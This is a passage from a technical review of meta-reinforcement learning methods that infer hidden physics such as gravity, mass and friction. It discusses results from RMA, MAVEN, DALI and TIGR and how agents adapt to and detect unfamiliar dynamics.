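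In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a specialist trained on nearly the same physics scores 1. In each pair of scores, the first is for contexts inside the training range and the second is for contexts outside it.

| What varies | Context hidden | True context given |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images: pole length | 1.00 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.37 |
| Walking robot: gravity | 0.97 → 0.76 | 0.99 → 0.81 |
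| Walking robot: motor strength | 0.96 → 0.57 | 1.00 → 0.67 |
| Walking robot: both | 0.97 → 0.76 | 0.98 → 0.68 |

Inside the training range, the agent without the context already performed close to a specialist, so better inference could have added very little. Outside the range, the true context usually helped but still left a large shortfall. An agent can be given the exact length of an unfamiliar pole and still fail to balance it, because its policy and world model never trained on that length. When gravity and motor strength varied together, the agent with the true context did worse outside the range than the one without it.

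Prasanna and colleagues also had the models redraw images of unfamiliar poles. When the real pole was longer than any in training, a model that received the context only as part of its observation drew the longest pole from training. cRSSM drew that same pole with some extra pixels at the top. These are only a few example images, but the first result resembles a belief that settles on the nearest familiar task.

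Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, replaced the true context with an inferred one. Their method, DALI, adds a context encoder to Dreamer. The encoder reads the last K steps of observations and actions and outputs an estimate *z*, which a second network uses to predict the next observation. Training minimises

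‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, z)‖²

where *o* is an observation. An optional second loss keeps *z* consistent with Dreamer's own internal state. The designers can then feed *z* only to the part of Dreamer that processes observations, or to the whole world model and the policy. Rewards play no part in the encoder's input or its main loss, so this is inference from dynamics in the strict sense.

Röder and colleagues report that DALI scored up to 96.4 per cent higher than agents without context and often beat agents given the true context at extrapolation. An inferred estimate can't contain more information about gravity than the true value, but it may be easier to use if an unfamiliar gravity produces an estimate close to those from training. Yu and colleagues' pole-swinging results from 2017 could have the same explanation. In another test, changing the part of *z* that encodes gravity made simulated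 objects fall faster or slower, so the world model uses that information.

They also prove that short windows are enough to infer the context. The required window length grows like log(1/δ)/λ, where δ is the share of the information that *z* may miss and λ measures how quickly the system's distant past stops mattering. The proof assumes that the policy explores enough for different contexts to produce different trajectories, so it doesn't cover an agent that never steps on the ice. It also assumes that all contexts come from a single distribution, so it gives no guarantee for extrapolation.

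The theorem measures the information in a context by its differential entropy, which depends on the units. If gravity varies uniformly over a range of 10 metres per second squared, the entropy is 2.3 nats. In kilometres per second squared it is −4.6 nats, so any encoder satisfies the bound.

### Latent context learning

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* adds context inference to a behaviour foundation model. Such a model trains without rewards, learning features φ(s) for each state and a policy π(a | s, w) that tries to maximise any reward of the form φ(s)·w. At test time, the agent estimates the weights *w* by linear regression on the rewards it receives and gives them to the policy, which needs no further training.

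This approach handles an unknown reward but not unknown dynamics. In a grid world where a hidden permutation scrambled the labels of the cells, the model adapted to new rewards as long as the permutation stayed the same. When training included several permutations, its performance collapsed because it learned one average policy for all of them.

Latent context learning supplies the missing estimate. An encoder turns each step into a short vector hₜ, and a transformer reads the history of these vectors and outputs a context estimate cₜ. Training minimises two losses with equal weight:

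−cos( F(hₜ, aₜ, cₜ), h⁻ₜ₊₁ ) + ½ ‖ G(hₜ, hₜ₊₁, cₜ, cₜ₊₁) − aₜ ‖²

In the first term, network F predicts the next latent vector, and the loss falls as the angle between the prediction and the target h⁻ₜ₊₁ shrinks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target. Predicting this short vector scales more easily than predicting every number in a large observation.

In the second loss term, network G infers the action that caused the change. A robot can produce the same acceleration by pushing a light box weakly or a heavy box strongly. G can recover the force only if the context estimate includes the box's mass, so this term trains the transformer to infer the mass.

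The transformer needs past actions to infer the physics, but G could copy the answer if aₜ were among its inputs. The encoder therefore receives actions two steps late, so hₜ₊₁ contains aₜ₋₁, and aₜ first appears in hₜ₊₂.

The behaviour model receives cₜ along with the state, and its learning rule doesn't change. Designers can train the context networks first, freeze them, then train the behaviour model on their output. Training the context networks first on a large set of tasks helped when the behaviour model had few training tasks. When both parts used the same data, training them together worked about as well as training them separately.

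The main test of changed physics used a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded human movements. During training, the wind varied in strength and direction, and gravity varied from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal. The table gives the average error in joint positions.

| Training | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| No wind or gravity changes | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied physics, no context estimate | 132.7 | 151.6 |
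| Varied physics, context from predicting raw states | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Varied physics, latent context learning | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Inside the range, varied training raised the error from 117.2 to 132.7, and latent context learning removed 72 per cent of that increase. In one example, the model without a context estimate tried to stand up as if the wind were blowing from a different direction, and lost its balance.

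Outside the training range, most of the improvement over the model trained on normal physics came from varied training, which alone lowered the error by 43.1. Latent context learning lowered it by another 5.7. The paper doesn't give the wind and gravity values for these tests, so it's unclear how far outside the range they were. The humanoid's observations include a short history of joint readings and actions, so the model without a context estimate may also have inferred some of the physics.

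MetaBFM, the full agent from the same work, combines the context estimate with ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. It also receives a bonus for reaching states where its latent predictions are poor, to encourage it to collect evidence about the physics. It trained on 10,000 random variations of a two-legged robot's body and floor friction, with walking as the only rewarded task. On unseen variations, it walked about as well as a standard meta-reinforcement learning agent. When the reward changed to walking backward or crouching, the standard agent failed to follow the new reward, while MetaBFM kept improving for many episodes.

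### Rapid motor adaptation on a walking robot

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied explicit context estimation to a real 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The method, rapid motor adaptation, is trained entirely in simulation and then runs on the robot without further training.

1. **Train a policy with the true physics.** The simulator provides 17 numbers, which include the friction, the load and its position, and the strength of each of the 12 motors. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, *z*. The policy receives *z*, the robot's state and its previous action, and outputs a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together over 1.2 billion steps.
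2. **Train a network to estimate *z*.** This adaptation module reads the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and learns to match the true *z* by minimising squared error. During this training, the robot walks using the module's own imperfect estimates, so the module learns from stumbles as well as good walking. Yu and colleagues used the same remedy in 2017.
3. **Run both networks on the robot.** The policy acts 100 times a second, and the module updates its estimate about 10 times a second.

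The module receives no rewards and relies on the difference between how the joints should have moved and how they did. It only has to recover the eight numbers that the policy uses, not every physical parameter, since different combinations of parameters can have the same effect on the robot.

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with a "robust" policy that trained on the same range of physics but without *z*, so it had to learn one way of walking that worked reasonably well across the whole range.

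| Method | Success (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the true *z* | 76.2 | 1.35 |
| RMA | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| Robust policy | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Estimating all 17 physical numbers | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| RMA with its adaptation module off | 52.1 | 1.15 |

RMA closed about 80 per cent of the gap in success between the robust policy and the policy with the true *z*, which is good evidence that its estimate helped. The drop with the module off is weaker evidence, because that policy had trained only with a correct *z* and then had to walk without one. The robust policy doesn't have this disadvantage, but it has no memory beyond its previous action. Kumar and colleagues say that a policy trained directly on the history walked unnaturally and performed poorly, but they don't give its scores. The table therefore supports using a history, but gives less evidence that a separate estimate is the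 best way to use it.

The test also combined several kinds of change. Loads went up to 7 kilograms, compared with 6 in training, and friction up to 6.0, compared with 4.5, with similar small extensions for the other parameters. If the simulator drew each parameter uniformly and independently, at most about one draw in ten had every parameter inside its training range, so most draws required slight extrapolation.

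With RMA, the real robot carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the training maximum. With the module off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward with loads above 8 kilograms. The robot with RMA also crossed foam and sand without a failure and walked down outdoor stairs in 70 per cent of trials, although its training had included neither soft ground nor stairs. Each indoor result comes from about five trials.

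To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues limited their indoor comparison to RMA, RMA without its adaptation module, and the manufacturer's controller. They didn't run the robust policy there, so the real-world tests can't show how much of RMA's success came from inference and how much a tolerant gait would have achieved. A test on an oily floor gave more direct evidence of inference. When the robot began to slip, two of the eight estimated numbers changed, and they stayed changed after it recovered its rhythm.

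### A quadrotor with extra weight and weak rotors

In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a small four-rotor drone that has to fly through a series of waypoints as quickly as possible. MAVEN's encoder combines recent transitions as PEARL's does, but it is trained to predict the next change in position and the reward. The encoder also receives past rewards, but these add almost nothing to the evidence from the transitions because, apart from a crash penalty, they depend only on the drone's progress and how smoothly its actions change.

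In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared MAVEN with a specialist for each mass and with a single policy trained on varied masses without a context estimate. The table gives the time in seconds to complete a track with a sharp turn. MAVEN and the single policy were trained on masses from 250 to 500 grams, so 550 grams requires extrapolation.

| Mass | Specialist | Varied training only | MAVEN |
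|---|---|---|---|
| 260 g | 1.54 | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 330 g | 1.67 | 2.53 | 1.67 |
| 440 g | 1.78 | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| 550 g | 2.12 | 3.07 | 2.13 |

The policy without an estimate had to fly in a way that also worked for heavier drones. With the 260-gram drone, it used more than 80 per cent throttle for only 47 per cent of the flight, against 69 per cent for MAVEN and 71 per cent for the specialist. At 440 grams, this way of flying happened to suit the drone, and the difference almost disappeared. We would expect this pattern if MAVEN's advantage came from inferring the mass.

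In another simulation, one rotor lost part of its maximum thrust, by up to 50 per cent during training. Over 100 random tracks, the policy with varied training succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at losses up to 45 per cent. At a 60 per cent loss, it succeeded only 31 per cent of the time, while MAVEN succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. A version whose encoder trained on the critic's errors, as in PEARL, also coped with the loss but flew more slowly. Tolerating the loss was therefore nearly enough within the training range, and estimating it mattered more just outside that range.

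The comparison still lacks an agent with memory but no separate encoder. Another useful test would be to feed MAVEN the estimate from a drone with a different mass. If MAVEN then flew worse, that would show directly that its policy relies on the estimate.

Zhou and colleagues then flew a real drone through the same course three times without landing, adding weight with magnets while it hovered between runs. At 330, 440 and 550 grams, the drone took 2.68, 3.22 and 3.52 seconds, close to the simulated times of 2.50, 2.98 and 3.47. It also completed its courses with a small propeller on one rotor, which cut that rotor's thrust by about 70 per cent. They tested the policy without an estimate only in simulation, so the real flights show that MAVEN works on a physical drone but not how much its inference contributed.

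### When the physics changes within an episode

When someone attached a magnet to the hovering drone, the drone had to replace an estimate that had been correct. An agent that assumes its task never changes does this badly because it gives old and new evidence equal weight.

Suppose an agent has spent 200 steps on slippery floor A and gathered about 45 nats of evidence for A. The floor then changes to B. Each step on B adds an average of 0.311 nats of evidence for B, so the agent needs about 145 steps to return to even odds. If it had spent 2,000 steps on A, it would need about 1,450.

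An agent that uses only its last 30 steps recovers much faster. After about 13 steps on B, the new evidence in this window balances the old, however long the agent was on A. But a window also discards useful evidence when the floor hasn't changed. With 30 steps, the agent identifies the wrong floor about 3 per cent of the time on A and 2 per cent on B. With 10 steps, it reacts sooner but is wrong 7 per cent of the time on A and 17 per cent on B.

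If the agent knows how often tasks change, it can forget gradually instead. Suppose the floor is redrawn at random with probability 0.01 per step. After each update, the agent should replace its belief with

0.99 × (current belief) + 0.01 × (initial belief)

If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5, its belief in either floor can never exceed 0.995, or odds of 199 to 1, so it needs at most about 17 steps, on average, to return to even odds after a change.

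In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Nonstationary and Nonparametric Environments*, Bing, Knak and colleagues present TIGR, an agent that infers its task from a window of recent transitions. At every step, a recurrent encoder reads the window and produces a new task estimate, which the policy uses immediately. The encoder learns by predicting next states and rewards. PEARL can't adapt this way because it keeps one estimate for a whole episode and ignores the order of the transitions. TIGR worked better with a window of 64 steps than with one of 32.

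One test of TIGR used a simulated two-legged robot with eight kinds of task, such as running forwards, standing up and jumping. The task changed every 80 steps without a reset, and the robot moved towards each new target except in front flips, which it had never learned. The robot's body and surroundings stayed the same, so the agent could detect the change only from the rewards. The test therefore shows that a window of recent experience lets an agent replace an old task estimate, but it does not show that the agent can detect a change in dynamics.

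In RMA's simulation, the physics changed with probability 0.01 per step, or about once a second, compared with once every 2.5 seconds in training. About 40 per cent of the module's half-second windows would therefore have contained a change, yet RMA came within three percentage points of the policy given the true *z*. MAVEN's training buffer holds 256 transitions. If its buffer in flight has the same limit, data collected before a change in mass would be gone after about 2.6 seconds.

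### Training on the hardest tasks

The physics can stay within the training range while some tasks become more common. Suppose 90 per cent of training floors are type A and 10 per cent are type B, and the agent does not infer which type it is on. The icy shortcut earns 9 points per trip on A and 6 on B, averaging 8.7, while the dry route earns 8 on both. Ordinary training therefore favours the shortcut, but the dry route becomes better once more than a third of floors are type B.

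One remedy is to maximise the average return over only the tasks with the lowest returns. If these are the worst 10 per cent, the agent in this example chooses the dry route. It gains 2 points per trip on B and loses 1 on A, which lowers its average return by 0.7 points while A remains common. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) applies this objective to meta-reinforcement learning by giving the agent difficult tasks more often during training.

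An agent that infers its task can avoid much of this loss, because it can take the shortcut on A and the dry route on B. But if it trains on difficult tasks more often than it will meet them, it learns the wrong initial belief. If half its training floors are type B, a single slip raises its belief in B to 0.8. The true share is 10 per cent, so the correct belief after a slip is 0.31. On floor A, the agent needs about ten extra steps to make up for this mistake.

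Packer and colleagues tested an earlier method, EPOpt, which ran 100 episodes at a time and eventually trained only on the 10 with the lowest rewards. With PPO, it raised interpolation from 70.6 to 85.2 per cent and extrapolation from 48.4 to 59.3. The expected drop in average performance didn't appear, probably because ordinary PPO had not fully learned the harder settings. But EPOpt did worse than PPO alone on three of the six problems, and with A2C it mostly failed to learn. It also selects episodes by reward, so an unlucky episode in an easy setting can count as a hard one.

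### Noticing an unfamiliar task

Training on difficult tasks doesn't help if the current task resembles none of them. An agent can check for this by comparing its prediction errors with those it would expect on a familiar task.

For example, an agent trained on floors with slip rates of 0.1 and 0.4 could count its slips over 100 steps. The average would be 10 on the first floor and 40 on the second. If the agent allows three standard deviations either way, up to 19 slips fit the first floor and 26 to 54 fit the second, so a count of 20 to 25 fits neither. On a floor with a slip rate of 0.25, the count falls in that gap only about 45 per cent of the time. With 200 steps the two ranges are further apart, and the count falls between them about 94 per cent of the time. Detecting an unfamiliar floor this way is much slower than recognising a familiar one, which takes 15 to 20 steps.

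An agent with a context encoder could use its prediction network's errors to detect shifted dynamics, as Zintgraf and colleagues suggested for VariBAD. The encoder's uncertainty estimate is less reliable because, in both MAVEN and PEARL, it shrinks with every new transition, whether or not the transitions are consistent with each other.

Alternatively, the agent could detect an unfamiliar task by checking whether its estimate lies far from those it produced in training. Bing and colleagues trained TIGR to run at speeds of 0 to 2 and then gave it targets of up to 4. In a one-dimensional t-SNE plot, the new estimates roughly continued the trend from the familiar speeds. But t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances, so the plot is weak evidence that this check would work.

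An alarm is also useful only if the agent can respond well to it, and switching to a cautious policy that tolerates many conditions may not help. In MAVEN's simulations, such a policy failed far more often than the adaptive one once the thrust loss exceeded the training range.
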